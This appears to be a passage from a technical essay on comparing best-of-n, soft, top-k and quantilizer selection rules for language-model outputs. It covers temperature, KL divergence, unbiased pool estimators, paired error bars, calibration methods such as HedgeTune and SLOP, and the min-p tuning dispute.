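Warm sampling looks less attractive with a learned scorer. In *CarBoN*, Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025) ran best-of-n with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 and n up to 64. Accuracy was generally higher at lower temperatures and dropped sharply at 1.6, but extra candidates added little at very low temperatures, so they chose 0.8 as a compromise.

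Tang and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each problem. They drew half the candidates at 0.8, fitted the temperature to the highest-scored quarter of them, and drew the other half at the fitted value. The fitted temperature rose with n and problem difficulty, but fitting it did not reliably improve best-of-n accuracy. For the same Llama model, accuracy changed by +1.8 points at n = 16, −1.0 at n = 64 and +0.4 at n = 256.

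The best temperature does not always depend on the method. *ETS* (2026), which guides generation towards high rewards without further training, reports that its method and best-of-n had the same best temperature. Wu et al. and Tang et al. measured hard selection and voting, so the idea that soft and quantile rules favour cooler sampling is still supported mainly by arithmetic like that above.

### Two comparisons with one reference

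An experimenter should therefore run two comparisons. In the first, every rule uses the same candidates at the same temperature, so any difference comes from the rule. The experimenter should repeat this comparison at two or three temperatures, since the example above gave differences of 8 and 39 points for the same pair of rules. In the second, each rule uses the temperature at which it did best on the calibration set. A developer needs this comparison when choosing between two finished systems.

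The second comparison has to tune the sampling temperature and the selection strength together. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that, for a fixed number of candidates, the error is lowest at an intermediate selection strength. That strength depends on how far the scorer departs from the truth. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the best degree of greediness also depends on the distribution of the highest proxy rewards. Sampling temperature can change that distribution, so a λ tuned at temperature 0.6 may be a poor choice at temperature 1.

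Both comparisons should measure KL divergence from the same fixed reference, such as the model at temperature 1. If p_T is the distribution at the temperature in use and w is the factor by which the rule multiplies an answer's probability, the divergence is the average over returned answers of

$$\ln w(y) + \ln\frac{p_T(y)}{p_1(y)}.$$

The formulas given earlier cover only the first term, and the second can be larger. Suppose an answer contains 50 tokens for which the model has three choices, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model is certain of every other token. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, a divergence of 0.057 nats for each of these tokens. Over all 50, this comes to 2.85 nats before any selection, which is more than the 1.84 nats from best-of-16. The answer with the most likely token each time becomes about 900,000 times as probable,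 so a quantilizer's cap of 1/q no longer holds relative to the model at temperature 1.

The fixed reference should also have no top-p cut, a common setting that removes the least likely tokens at each step. If a rule can return an answer containing a token that the reference has removed, the KL divergence is infinite.

### Tempering the reference model

Wang and colleagues build the reference model's temperature into soft selection. Their target distribution, with λ for selection strength, is

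$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha}\, e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

The exponent α is an inverse temperature. At α = 1 the target is the ordinary exponential tilt, at α = 0 the reference model has no influence, and as α goes to infinity with λ fixed, the target approaches the model's most probable answer. To approximate the target, an experimenter draws candidates as usual and adds (α − 1) × ln p(y) to λ times the proxy reward before the soft pick. The experimenter can therefore test several values of α on one stored set of candidates, though this only reweights the stored answers.

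This tempering acts on complete answers, whereas sampling temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has one. Token-by-token sampling near temperature 0 always starts with A. A very large α instead favours the answer that starts with B, because that answer has a probability of 0.4 and each answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. Long answers also have lower probabilities than short ones, so Wang and colleagues divided log-probabilities by answer length in their GSM8K experiments.

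The two kinds of temperature are the same when an answer is a single token. Wang and colleagues tested this case on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text. On 4,041 held-out questions, answer letters sampled from the model were right 63.4% of the time, and its most probable letters were right 66.1% of the time. Neither baseline used a reward model, so the 2.7-point gap comes from temperature alone. If researchers compared a hard rule starting from the greedy setting with a mild rule starting from ordinary sampling, readers could mistake a gap of this size for an alignment tax.

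### One stored pool for every rule

At a given temperature, every selection rule should choose from the same pool of candidates. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, did this when they used best-of-8 to compare ways of training reward models. They generated eight answers for each of 1,000 prompts once, scored them once with each judge, and reused them for every method and training run. For the random-pick baseline, they averaged the judge scores of the eight answers instead of picking one, which removes the noise from picking at random.

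A pool of M answers also makes it possible to estimate the accuracy of best-of-n for any n up to M. Sort the answers by proxy reward, lowest first, and let g_i be the true reward of the i-th. Answer i wins if the set of n contains it and the other n − 1 candidates all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Averaging over all possible sets gives

$$\hat{V}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\, g_i.$$

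*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this estimator is unbiased when the same reward ranks and judges the answers. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) uses the same average over sets but ranks the answers with one reward model and judges them with another, which is the case that matters here. The estimator is unbiased because any n answers from the pool have the same distribution as n fresh draws.

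For M = 5 and n = 2 there are 10 possible pairs, and the weights from the lowest-scored answer to the highest are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In the earlier example, the answers in that order are E, D, C, B and A, and only C and B are correct, so the estimate is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The earlier figure for best-of-2 was 48% because A to E were then the only answers the model could give, and it could draw the same one twice. Here they are a sample from a larger distribution.

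For the same reason, an experimenter who resamples a pool should draw without replacement. Sixteen draws with replacement from 64 stored answers contain only about 14 different ones, so the result understates the strength of best-of-16.

The binomial coefficients overflow ordinary computer arithmetic when M is large, so it is easier to start with the top answer's weight, n/M, and work down, multiplying the weight of answer i by (i − n)/(i − 1) to get the weight of answer i − 1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* avoids the overflow in a similar way, by cancelling factors.

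The calculation changes slightly when scores tie. If E answers score no higher than a given value and L score strictly lower, the top score equals that value in C(E, n) − C(L, n) of the sets of n answers, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* shows. With random tie-breaking, each of those sets contributes the average true reward of the tied answers. For an exact checker and a pool of M answers, c of them correct, this gives 1 − C(M − c, n)/C(M, n), the formula that Wu and colleagues use.

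Top-k-of-n also has an exact estimator. Answer i is the j-th best in C(M − i, j − 1) × C(i − 1, n − j) of the sets. Its weight is the sum of these counts for j from 1 to k, divided by k × C(M, n). For the five answers, the estimate is 55% for top-2-of-3 and 40% for best-of-3.

### Averaging over the soft pick

Soft selection has no such shortcut, because its probabilities depend on all the scores in the set. The experimenter has to draw many random sets of n answers from the pool and calculate the expected true reward in each. This is the sum of each answer's true reward multiplied by its selection probability. Wang and colleagues use this method to calculate the objective for tuning their weights.

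Drawing a single answer from each lottery would add noise that best-of-n doesn't have. In the five-answer example, soft best-of-5 is right 42% of the time, so a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.49. If all 500 prompts on a benchmark were like this one, the draws alone would give a 95% interval of ±4.3 points.

The set size must also match the rule. Applying the soft formula to all 128 answers in a pool gives soft best-of-128, which is a different rule from soft best-of-16. The published version of chi-squared selection draws twice, so it needs two separate groups of answers from the pool.

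### When the selecting scores also judge the winner

Some experiments use a language model as the judge and treat its scores as the true reward. If they also use those same scores to select answers, the comparison is biased in favour of hard selection. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the judge adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top score is then 1.77 too high and the top four scores are 1.20 too high, so best-of-16 would appear to beat top-4-of-16 by 0.57.

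Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study pools in which each answer has K independent scores from the same judge. They prove that an estimator using only those scores can be exactly unbiased if and only if the rule selects on fewer than K of them. For example, the experimenter can select on three scores and use a fourth to evaluate the winner. A system that selects on all K needs one fresh score for the winner. Evaluating the winner on a separate score removes the bias caused by random noise, but not the bias caused by errors that the judge makes every time.

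### What resampling a pool cannot show

Some authors resample a pool ten times and report the standard deviation of the ten results. That standard deviation measures how much the result depends on which stored answers each set contains, but not how much it would change with other prompts, because all ten resamples use the same prompts.

The difference can be large. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for single-sample accuracy on 1,119 GSM8K questions, alongside an average over different values of n. If the chance of a correct answer has a standard deviation of 0.35 across questions, the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of about 1 point.

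Resampling also gives little information when n is a large fraction of M. Two random sets of 32 from a pool of 64 share 16 answers on average, and the two top-scored answers in the pool receive 75% of the weight in the best-of-32 estimate. Ten thousand resamples would agree closely, but mostly because they keep selecting the same two answers. At n = M, only one set is possible. Drawing 16 from 256 is much safer, because two sets share only one answer on average.

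### Paired differences between rules

The most useful error bar is on the difference between the rules. For each prompt, subtract the mild rule's expected true reward from the hard rule's, with both estimated from that prompt's pool. The average of these differences over m prompts is the alignment tax. If their standard deviation is s, the 95% interval is about

$$\pm\, 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

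With 500 prompts and s = 0.3, the interval is ±2.6 points. If the measured drop in accuracy were 2 points, the interval would run from −0.6 to 4.6, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether mild selection lowers accuracy. An 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 2 points would require about 1,770 prompts.

Pairing helps because prompts that are hard for one rule are usually hard for the other. If each rule's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts and the two rules ran on separate sets of 500 prompts, the interval on the difference would be ±5.0 points. Matching the precision of the paired comparison would then take about 3.6 times as many prompts. Two rules at different temperatures can't share candidates, but the experimenter can still pair them by running both on the same prompts.

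The prompts are the independent observations, so 16 answers to each of 500 prompts give 500 observations, not 8,000. More answers per prompt reduce the noise in each prompt's difference, while more prompts also reduce the error from the choice of prompts. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, should resample whole prompts, each with its full pool of answers.

Published gains are often smaller than these intervals. The full method in *CarBoN* adjusts both the temperature and the model's token preferences. At n = 256, using a variant of best-of-n that adds up the scores of matching answers, it raised the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.8% to 51.8%, a net gain of five problems. Even if the method had gained five problems and lost none, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. *CarBoN* reports gains of 1.0 to 2.2 points on all four models, which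 makes a real effect more plausible, but all four were tested on the same 500 problems.

The ScienceQA gap is easier to distinguish from chance. Even if the per-question differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval on 4,041 questions would be ±1.5 points, well below the gap of 2.7.

### Answer extraction and length limits

A narrow error bar doesn't rule out grading mistakes that affect one rule more than another. Most automatic graders first extract a final answer from the text. In their GSM8K experiments, Wang and colleagues looked for a number after the words "Final answer:", or took the last number in the response if those words were missing, and compared it with the known solution as text. They also stopped each response at 1,024 tokens, so if a response was cut off before its conclusion, the grader may have graded a number from the middle of the working.

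*ETS* describes an even simpler grader for GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The grader takes the first capital letter in the response as the answer, so applied literally, it would count any response beginning "After eliminating" as choosing option A.

These errors matter more when they affect some rules more than others. This can happen because reward models can favour a particular length or format, and hard selection then returns more answers of that kind. Suppose 3% of the answers returned by best-of-16 hit the length limit, compared with 1% for the mild rule, and half of them would have been correct if finished. If the grader marks them all wrong, measured accuracy falls by one percentage point more under hard selection than under mild selection. Sampling at a higher temperature can have a similar effect, because it can produce more rambling or badly formatted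 answers.

Grading errors can also favour hard selection. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 check the reasoning behind correct answers to competition problems that a model solved less than 3% of the time, and found that the extra right answers in the run of 13,312 attempts were guesses. If a model can guess an answer 1% of the time, best-of-16 with an answer checker is marked correct 14.9% of the time, and top-8-of-16 only 2.0% of the time. Mild selection would appear about 13 points worse on problems that the model can't really solve.

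For each rule, the experimenter should report how many returned answers hit the length limit, needed the fallback extraction or gave no answer. If these counts differ between rules, the experimenter should regenerate the pools with a higher limit and grade a sample of the affected answers by hand. Dropping the failed answers would create a new bias, because each rule would then be judged on a different set of prompts.

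## Tuning every rule equally

Soft best-of-n and top-k-of-n selection both include best-of-n as one of their settings, so at equal n, a well-tuned version of either should lose almost no accuracy compared with best-of-n. When a study reports a large loss, the cause is a setting that was either not tuned for accuracy or chosen for another purpose, such as limiting harm.

### Why a tuned mild rule should not lose

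Either rule becomes best-of-n at its hard setting (λ = ∞ or k = 1), so a developer who searches all its settings will find one with at least the true reward of best-of-n on the same candidates.

The developer still has to find that setting from a limited calibration set. Suppose best-of-n is the best choice, and the developer compares it with one milder setting on 200 calibration prompts. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 2.1 points. A milder setting that is truly 1.6 points worse will look better, and be chosen, about 23% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.36 points. A gap of about this size gives the largest expected loss for two settings, because the developer would rarely choose a much worse setting and would lose little by choosing a slightly worse one. With 19 milder settings, all worse than best-of-n by the same amount and with independent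 errors, the expected loss would still be below 2.5 points.

A loss of 5 or 10 points therefore needs another explanation. Sometimes the developer accepted the loss in exchange for protection. If the scores are exact, top-4-of-16 loses 8.8 percentile points relative to best-of-16, but it caps expected harm at 4 times the reference model's instead of 16 times. A report of the 8.8 points should include both caps, because readers who see only the loss will think the rule is defective.

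The nesting argument fails in three situations:

- **The two rules have different numbers of candidates.** Soft best-of-5 contains best-of-5 but not best-of-16. With an exact checker and a 30% chance that each candidate is correct, no value of λ can raise soft best-of-5 above 83.2%, while best-of-16 reaches 99.7%.
- **The mild setting is fixed in advance.** A quantilizer with q = 0.1, or a search over λ that stops at 5, has no hard setting to fall back on.
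- **The rule has no hard limit.** The published version of chi-squared selection is an example, because it picks from fresh candidates. At its greediest setting, with 16 candidates in each group and percentiles as scores, the second group contains no acceptable answer about two-thirds of the time, and the procedure returns an unselected sample.

### An example in which tuning reverses the verdict

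Suppose the true reward of an answer equals its proxy-reward percentile up to 0.95, and is zero for the top 5% of answers. The reward model then ranks most answers perfectly but badly overrates the few it scores highest.

Best-of-n has an expected true reward of n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹, which is 0.39 at n = 16. A researcher might compare it with a quantilizer at q = 1/16, since both can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to 16. For q of at least 0.05, the quantilizer's expected true reward is

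$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{0.04875}{q},$$

which is 0.19 at q = 1/16. Quantilizing appears to cost 20 points. But the top sixteenth of answers is 6.25% of the total and the flawed answers are 5%, so this setting returns a flawed answer 80% of the time. Both rules do worse than a single unselected sample, which averages 0.45.

Matching the two rules on KL divergence instead gives q = 0.16 and a true reward of 0.61, so the quantilizer now appears to gain 22 points. If each rule uses its own best setting, the results are as follows:

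| Rule | Best setting | True reward | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, known cutoff | q = 0.31 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Top-k-of-16 | k = 5 | 0.67 | 3.2 |
| Chi-squared, unlimited candidates | β = 0.13 | 0.65 | 3.9 |
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.62 | 4 |
| Exponential tilt | λ = 4.6 | 0.59 | 4.6 |

With the same reward model and the same candidates, the quantilizer has gone from 20 points behind to 7 points ahead. Not every mild rule benefits as much. The tilt stays below best-of-4 even at its best λ, although soft best-of-n can reach 0.62 if the developer also tunes n.

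The size of these gaps depends on the shape of the error chosen for this example. If only the top 1% of answers were flawed, the quantilizer with q = 1/16 would beat best-of-16 by 0.81 to 0.79 without any tuning. If there were no flaw and true reward equalled the percentile, best-of-n would win at equal KL divergence. For example, best-of-4 would average 0.80, while a quantilizer with the same divergence would average 0.74.

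The direction of the result in the table depends less on the example. In best-of-n, the winner is equally likely to fall at any percentile above the second-best candidate, so best-of-n behaves like a quantilizer whose cutoff is the second-best score and changes with each set of candidates. Its expected true reward is an average of the quantilizer's true reward over many values of q. Since an average can't exceed its highest value, a quantilizer with a known cutoff and the best q always does at least as well as best-of-n with the best n. A gentle decline in true reward at the highest scores favours best-of-n with fewer candidates only if q is fixed, the two rules must share a limit on something like KL divergence, or the developer must estimate the cutoff from a small sample.

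### Putting rewards on a common scale

Only soft and chi-squared selection depend on the scale of the scores, because the other rules use only their order. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the weights in soft or chi-squared selection, because the constant cancels in the softmax and moves the chi-squared cutoff by the same amount. But a fixed λ selects harder on prompts whose scores are more spread out.

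An experimenter who wants one λ to mean the same thing on every prompt has to rescale each prompt's scores separately. One common option is to divide the scores by their standard deviation, which keeps the relative sizes of the gaps, but 16 candidates give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are Gaussian, the estimate is typically off by about 18%, so the effective λ varies by about as much between sets.

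The other option is to convert scores to percentiles, as Khalaf and colleagues do. With a stored pool of M answers to the prompt, the answer ranked i-th from the bottom gets the percentile (i − 0.5)/M. A deployed system that draws only 16 candidates has no such pool, so it can only use ranks among those 16. If the i-th candidate from the bottom gets the score i/17, soft selection with λ = 17 returns the top candidate 63% of the time on every set, however far ahead its raw score is. With percentiles from a large pool, that chance would vary from set to set.

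The test has to scale scores in a way that the deployed system can carry out. An experimenter who scales scores with a pool of 128 answers and then reports results for soft best-of-16 has tested a rule that needs 128 draws. If the experimenter keeps raw scores instead, the search range for λ should be based on the spread of those scores.

### A fair search

For a comparison with at most 16 candidates, a fair search could proceed like this:

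1. Divide the prompts at random into a calibration set and a test set, keeping all the answers to a prompt on the same side.
2. Choose the same number of settings for each rule. Include no selection, and include the hard limit if the rule has one.
3. Measure every setting on the same stored candidates for the calibration prompts, and choose the best one for each rule.
4. Fix those choices and measure the paired difference on the test prompts.
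5. Publish the true reward at every setting, with the chosen settings marked.

The following grid gives each of four rules eight settings:

| Rule | Settings, from mildest to greediest |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 |
| Top-k-of-16 | k = 16, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Quantilizer | q = 1, 3/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/4, 3/16, 1/8, 1/16 |
| Soft best-of-16, percentile scores | λ = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, ∞ |

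A grid this coarse is often good enough. In the example with the flawed top 5%, the best quantilizer on the grid has q = 3/8 and a true reward of 0.683, half a point below the true optimum.

Equal numbers of trials matter most when an author chooses settings and reports their accuracy on the same prompts. Suppose every setting of two rules is equally accurate and each measured accuracy has an independent error of 2.1 points. On average, the best of 20 settings will look 4.0 points better than it is and the best of 2 settings only 1.2 points better, so the rule with more trials will appear to win by 2.8 points. A separate test set removes this bias, but the rule with more trials may still have found a better setting, so the experimenter needs both a separate test set and equal numbers of trials.

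The rules also have to have the same number of tuned parameters. Soft best-of-n has two, n and λ, so a grid with eight values of each has 64 settings. To match the rules, the experimenter can fix n at 16 for soft selection or give best-of-n a second parameter, such as the sampling temperature. The range of values each rule is allowed matters too. Wang and colleagues let the weight on the proxy reward become negative, which helps when the proxy is wrong more often than chance. A hard rule with the same freedom would return the lowest-scored candidate on such a benchmark.

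Step 5 keeps a lucky or unlucky choice of setting from misleading readers. In the example, every q from 0.17 to 0.59 beats best-of-4, so a developer could miss the best setting by a wide margin and still gain. If the quantilizer had won only between 0.30 and 0.32, the same peak would be of little practical use. Readers can see this difference in the full curve but not in a single figure. A reader who wants to cap the largest probability ratio at 4 can also use the curve to look up how much capability is lost at that cap.

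### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses an equation instead of a grid to find the setting at which true reward stops rising. It works for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. It needs only a set of answers, each with a proxy reward and a true reward, and no access to the language model.

1. Convert the proxy rewards to percentiles. Each answer now has a percentile u and a true reward r(u).
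2. Write down the density p_θ(u) that the rule gives to each percentile at setting θ, where θ is n, λ or the Poisson mean μ.
3. Work out ψ(u, θ), the rate at which the logarithm of that density changes as θ increases. It is positive for the answers that stronger selection favours and negative for the rest.
4. Add up r(u) × ψ(u, θ) × p_θ(u) over the answers. The result approximates

$$R(\theta) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,\psi(u,\theta)\,p_\theta(u)\,du,$$

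which is the slope of expected true reward.

5. Find the θ at which R is zero, by bisection or Newton's method. For best-of-n, round it to a whole number.

For best-of-n, setting R to zero gives the threshold equation from earlier. In the example with the flawed top 5%, its solution is n = 3.94, which rounds to 4. For Best-of-Poisson, ψ is u − 1 + u/(μu + 1).

Soft best-of-n has no simple density at finite n, so HedgeTune simulates it. It draws sets of n percentiles, calculates each candidate's selection probability and picks one candidate according to those probabilities. Here ψ is the picked candidate's percentile minus the probability-weighted average of the set. The printed pseudocode also multiplies by the picked candidate's selection probability, which counts that probability twice. The experimenter should either pick a candidate without this extra weighting or sum over all n candidates,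 each weighted by its probability. The sum is better because it avoids the noise of the pick.

A zero slope doesn't guarantee a maximum. If true reward falls and then rises, the root is the worst setting. If it only rises or only falls, there is no root, and the best setting is at one end of the range. The percentile curve can also have several peaks, and a root-finder may stop at a lower one. Plotting expected true reward over a grid of settings reveals all of these cases and takes little computation with a stored pool.

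True rewards take the most resources to obtain. Proxy rewards need only the reward model, so the experimenter can use thousands of answers to set the percentiles and obtain true rewards for a fraction of them. Choosing that fraction at random is inefficient because strong selection depends on a few high-scoring answers. Of 1,000 answers labelled at random, about 50 will fall in the top 5% by proxy reward, but best-of-16 picks from that top 5% more than half the time. As a rough guide, the effective number of labels is the total divided by 1 + χ², where χ² is the rule's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. For best-of-16, 1,000 random labels give an effective number of about 120. The experimenter can get more precise estimates from the same number of labels by labelling more of the high-scoring answers and reducing the weight of each to compensate.

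### Calibrating several weights at once

Wang and colleagues extend the idea to several scorers. Their sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP, raises each model's probability for an answer to a separate power, then multiplies the results. The powers are the weights, and they can have any size or sign. With one language model and one reward model, SLOP is the tempered soft selection described earlier, and the two weights are the exponent α and the strength λ. Wang and colleagues point out that fixing α at 1 and allowing only non-negative λ gives essentially HedgeTune.

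The calibration works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates from the reference model for each of k calibration prompts.
2. Record the true reward of every candidate and its score from every model. For a language model, the score is the logarithm of the answer's probability.
3. Set all the weights to 1.
4. Calculate each candidate's combined score, which is the weighted sum of its scores minus its log-probability under the reference model. The subtraction is necessary because the reference model has already influenced which candidates appear.
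5. Convert the combined scores within each prompt to selection probabilities with a softmax, and average the true reward under those probabilities over all prompts.
6. Change the weights slightly in the direction that raises this average, and return to step 4.

The direction in step 6 comes from the slope with respect to each model's weight. This slope is the covariance between that model's score and the true reward among a prompt's candidates, under the current selection probabilities, averaged over prompts. The weights stop moving when this average is zero for every model. This is HedgeTune's condition for λ, applied to each weight.

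Wang and colleagues used 200 calibration prompts and 500 steps, and tested on held-out prompts. On GSM8K, with up to 200 candidates per prompt, the procedure needs as many as 40,000 true rewards but only 200 reference answers, because a program can compare every candidate with the known solution. Without an automatic checker, a human would have to judge each candidate, so only a few per prompt would be practical.

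Sometimes no finite weights are best, as in the earlier Gaussian example, and the search would keep increasing them. Wang and colleagues prevented this for GSM8K by adding a small penalty on the squared weights. The penalty, or stopping after 500 steps, leaves the rule milder than its optimum, so soft selection can be less accurate than hard selection even after calibration. Testing the hard pick on the same combined score, as Wang and colleagues also did, remedies this and compares the rules themselves fairly. If soft selection uses four calibrated weights while best-of-n uses one uncalibrated scorer, most of the difference may come from the better scorer.

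They also tried setting the weights without any search. For every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same calibration prompt, they calculated how much higher each model scored the correct one. They then computed the weights from the means and covariances of these differences. This shortcut still needs true rewards to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It is also fragile when the models' scores overlap heavily, because a small error in the covariances can then change the weights a lot.

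### A published result that equal tuning changed

The dispute over min-p sampling shows how much unequal tuning can matter. Min-p chooses each token as the model writes, so it affects the candidate answers and not the selection among them, but evaluating it raises the same problem. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method, which keeps only the tokens whose probability is at least some fraction, such as 0.1, of the most likely token's. The older top-p method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. The organisers of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the min-p paper for an oral presentation.

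Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at fixed temperatures. For Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they report these accuracies on GSM8K, with standard errors of 1 to 1.5 points:

| Sampling temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | −0.9 points |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% | +3.2 points |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% | +17.7 points |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% | +6.2 points |

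Min-p scores almost 18 points higher than top-p at a temperature of 1.5. But both methods do best at 0.7, where top-p leads by less than the margin of error. Min-p has a large advantage only at temperatures that someone who wanted accurate answers wouldn't choose.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, tested whether min-p still has an advantage when every method is tuned equally. They tested nine models on GSM8K, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Min-p, top-p and top-k sampling (which keeps the k most likely tokens) each had six thresholds, giving 186 settings per method. Ordinary sampling has no threshold, so it had 31 settings. They averaged each setting over three random seeds. The experiments, including a later repeat, took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

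To equalise the tuning, they drew N settings at random for each method, for every N from 1 to 100, and recorded the highest score, averaged over 150 repetitions. The resulting curve shows the score a developer could expect from each method after trying N settings. An experimenter comparing selection rules can draw the same curve without repetitions, because the formula that estimates best-of-n from a stored pool also gives the expected highest score among N settings. Settings take the place of answers in the formula, and the benchmark score takes the place of both rewards.

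Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods at equal N. In a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three.

Two other parts of the original evidence had similar problems. In tests with a language model as judge, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as ordinary sampling. The published table also gave the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01%, against 50.14% at another threshold) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07%, against 50.43%). Using the higher figure for each would have reduced min-p's lead only from 1.9 to 1.6 points, so the unequal tuning is the more serious problem. The original analysis of the human ratings pooled all conditions, including one with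 a top-p threshold of 0.1, which Schaeffer and colleagues considered a poor choice that lowered top-p's average. In the high-diversity condition, min-p was significantly better in only 1 of 12 comparisons after correction for multiple testing.

In response, Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the GSM8K sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the sweep with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher for 2 of 12 models, both instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a new human study, in which they raised top-p's low threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from its data that min-p led only in conditions where it scored below its own best.

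A later version of the min-p paper keeps its main claims. Nguyen and colleagues defend fixed temperatures by arguing that users commonly pick one and keep it, and they say they took their thresholds from guidelines and earlier research. They also say min-p and top-p perform about equally at temperatures from 0 to 0.5.

That defence is reasonable for a user who needs a high temperature, perhaps to get varied stories. But a general claim of higher accuracy requires comparing each method at its best. The critique also has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues swept one benchmark, which some models may have trained on, and they selected each method's highest score on the same questions they used to report it. This inflates every method's peak, though by similar amounts when N is equal. They say that more research is needed to establish that all samplers perform alike after equal tuning.

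A study that tests best-of-n at eight values of n and soft selection at one value of λ has the same imbalance. The equal-N curve would show it, because at N = 1 the curve compares both rules at a typical setting rather than at their best.

### Tuning without true reward

HedgeTune and SLOP calibration both need true rewards, which are easy to get for maths problems but hard to get for advice or essays. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request. The compute matters less in calibration, which happens only once. Aminian and colleagues use a language-model judge as the true reward in their experiments.

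A judge works well as a substitute if its mistakes are unrelated to the proxy's. They then act as noise, and more labels average them out. Mistakes that the judge shares with the proxy are worse, because they hide the errors that the tuning should avoid. In the example with the flawed top 5%, suppose the judge recognises half of the flawed answers as worthless and rates the other half as highly as the proxy does. The effect on tuning is as follows:

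| Calibration with | Best-of-n: chosen n | True reward | Quantilizer: chosen q | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Judge that misses half the flaws | 6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Judge that misses all the flaws | 16 (the largest allowed) | 0.39 | 1/16 (the smallest allowed) | 0.19 |

Tuning with a half-fooled judge makes both rules somewhat too greedy, but it lowers each one's score by only about 2 points, and the quantilizer still wins. A judge with all the proxy's blind spots pushes both rules to their greediest settings and brings back the original, misleading result. Even the half-fooled judge would overstate the scores, giving best-of-6 an average of 0.73 when the true figure is 0.60. A judge can therefore be accurate enough for choosing a setting but too inaccurate for measuring the loss in capability.

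Experimenters can test whether the judge shares the proxy's errors by having people rate a small sample of answers. Most of the sample should come from the very top of the proxy's ranking, where shared errors do the most damage. If people rate those answers much lower than the judge does, the calibrated rules will favor the proxy's top answers too strongly.

Preference data are another substitute. Khalaf and colleagues say that a developer who has only preferences can still find a good setting by an ordinary search, but their own experiment found the best settings using scores from a gold reward model, which such a developer wouldn't have. The direct method is to show people the answers that two settings return for the same prompt and ask which is better. With 200 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large difference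 between settings but too large to choose among eight similar ones. People don't need to judge prompts on which both settings return the same answer. Best-of-16 and top-2-of-16 agree half the time if they choose from the same candidates, so comparing them takes half as many judgements.

Theory can't replace the labels. Aminian and colleagues argue that for a given n there is a best λ when the proxy makes errors, and that hard selection is preferable when it makes none. But they compare upper bounds on true reward, and those bounds depend on the size of the proxy's error, which nobody can measure without knowing some true rewards.

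A developer with no usable labels can still choose a setting based on its guarantee. If the application can tolerate at most five times the reference model's rate of some hidden harm, q = 0.2 or top-4-of-20 meets that limit whatever errors the reward model makes. The developer should report the loss of accuracy as unmeasured.

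## Whether published costs come from the rule or its settings

In the most direct published measurement, soft selection was between 0.4 and 2.6 percentage points less accurate than hard selection on GSM8K. Other experiments have found larger differences, in both directions. Most of those experiments ran the hard rule far past its best n, used a mild rule that couldn't select strongly, or changed the scores along with the rule.

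### Soft and hard selection with the same scores

Wang and colleagues made this measurement with four small language models. Each model served in turn as the reference model and generated up to 200 answers per problem. All four models then scored every answer by its average log-probability per token, and the SLOP calibration described earlier combined the four scores using one weight per model. Wang and colleagues used no separate reward model. They chose an answer from the same combined scores in two ways, by a soft pick and by taking the maximum.

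| Reference model | One sample | Best uncalibrated best-of-n | Soft, calibrated | Hard, calibrated | Cost of softness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.70% | 59.37% | 60.13% | 62.76% | 2.63 points |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.08% | 63.21% | 64.23% | 65.96% | 1.73 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.58% | 75.51% | 76.05% | 76.93% | 0.88 points |
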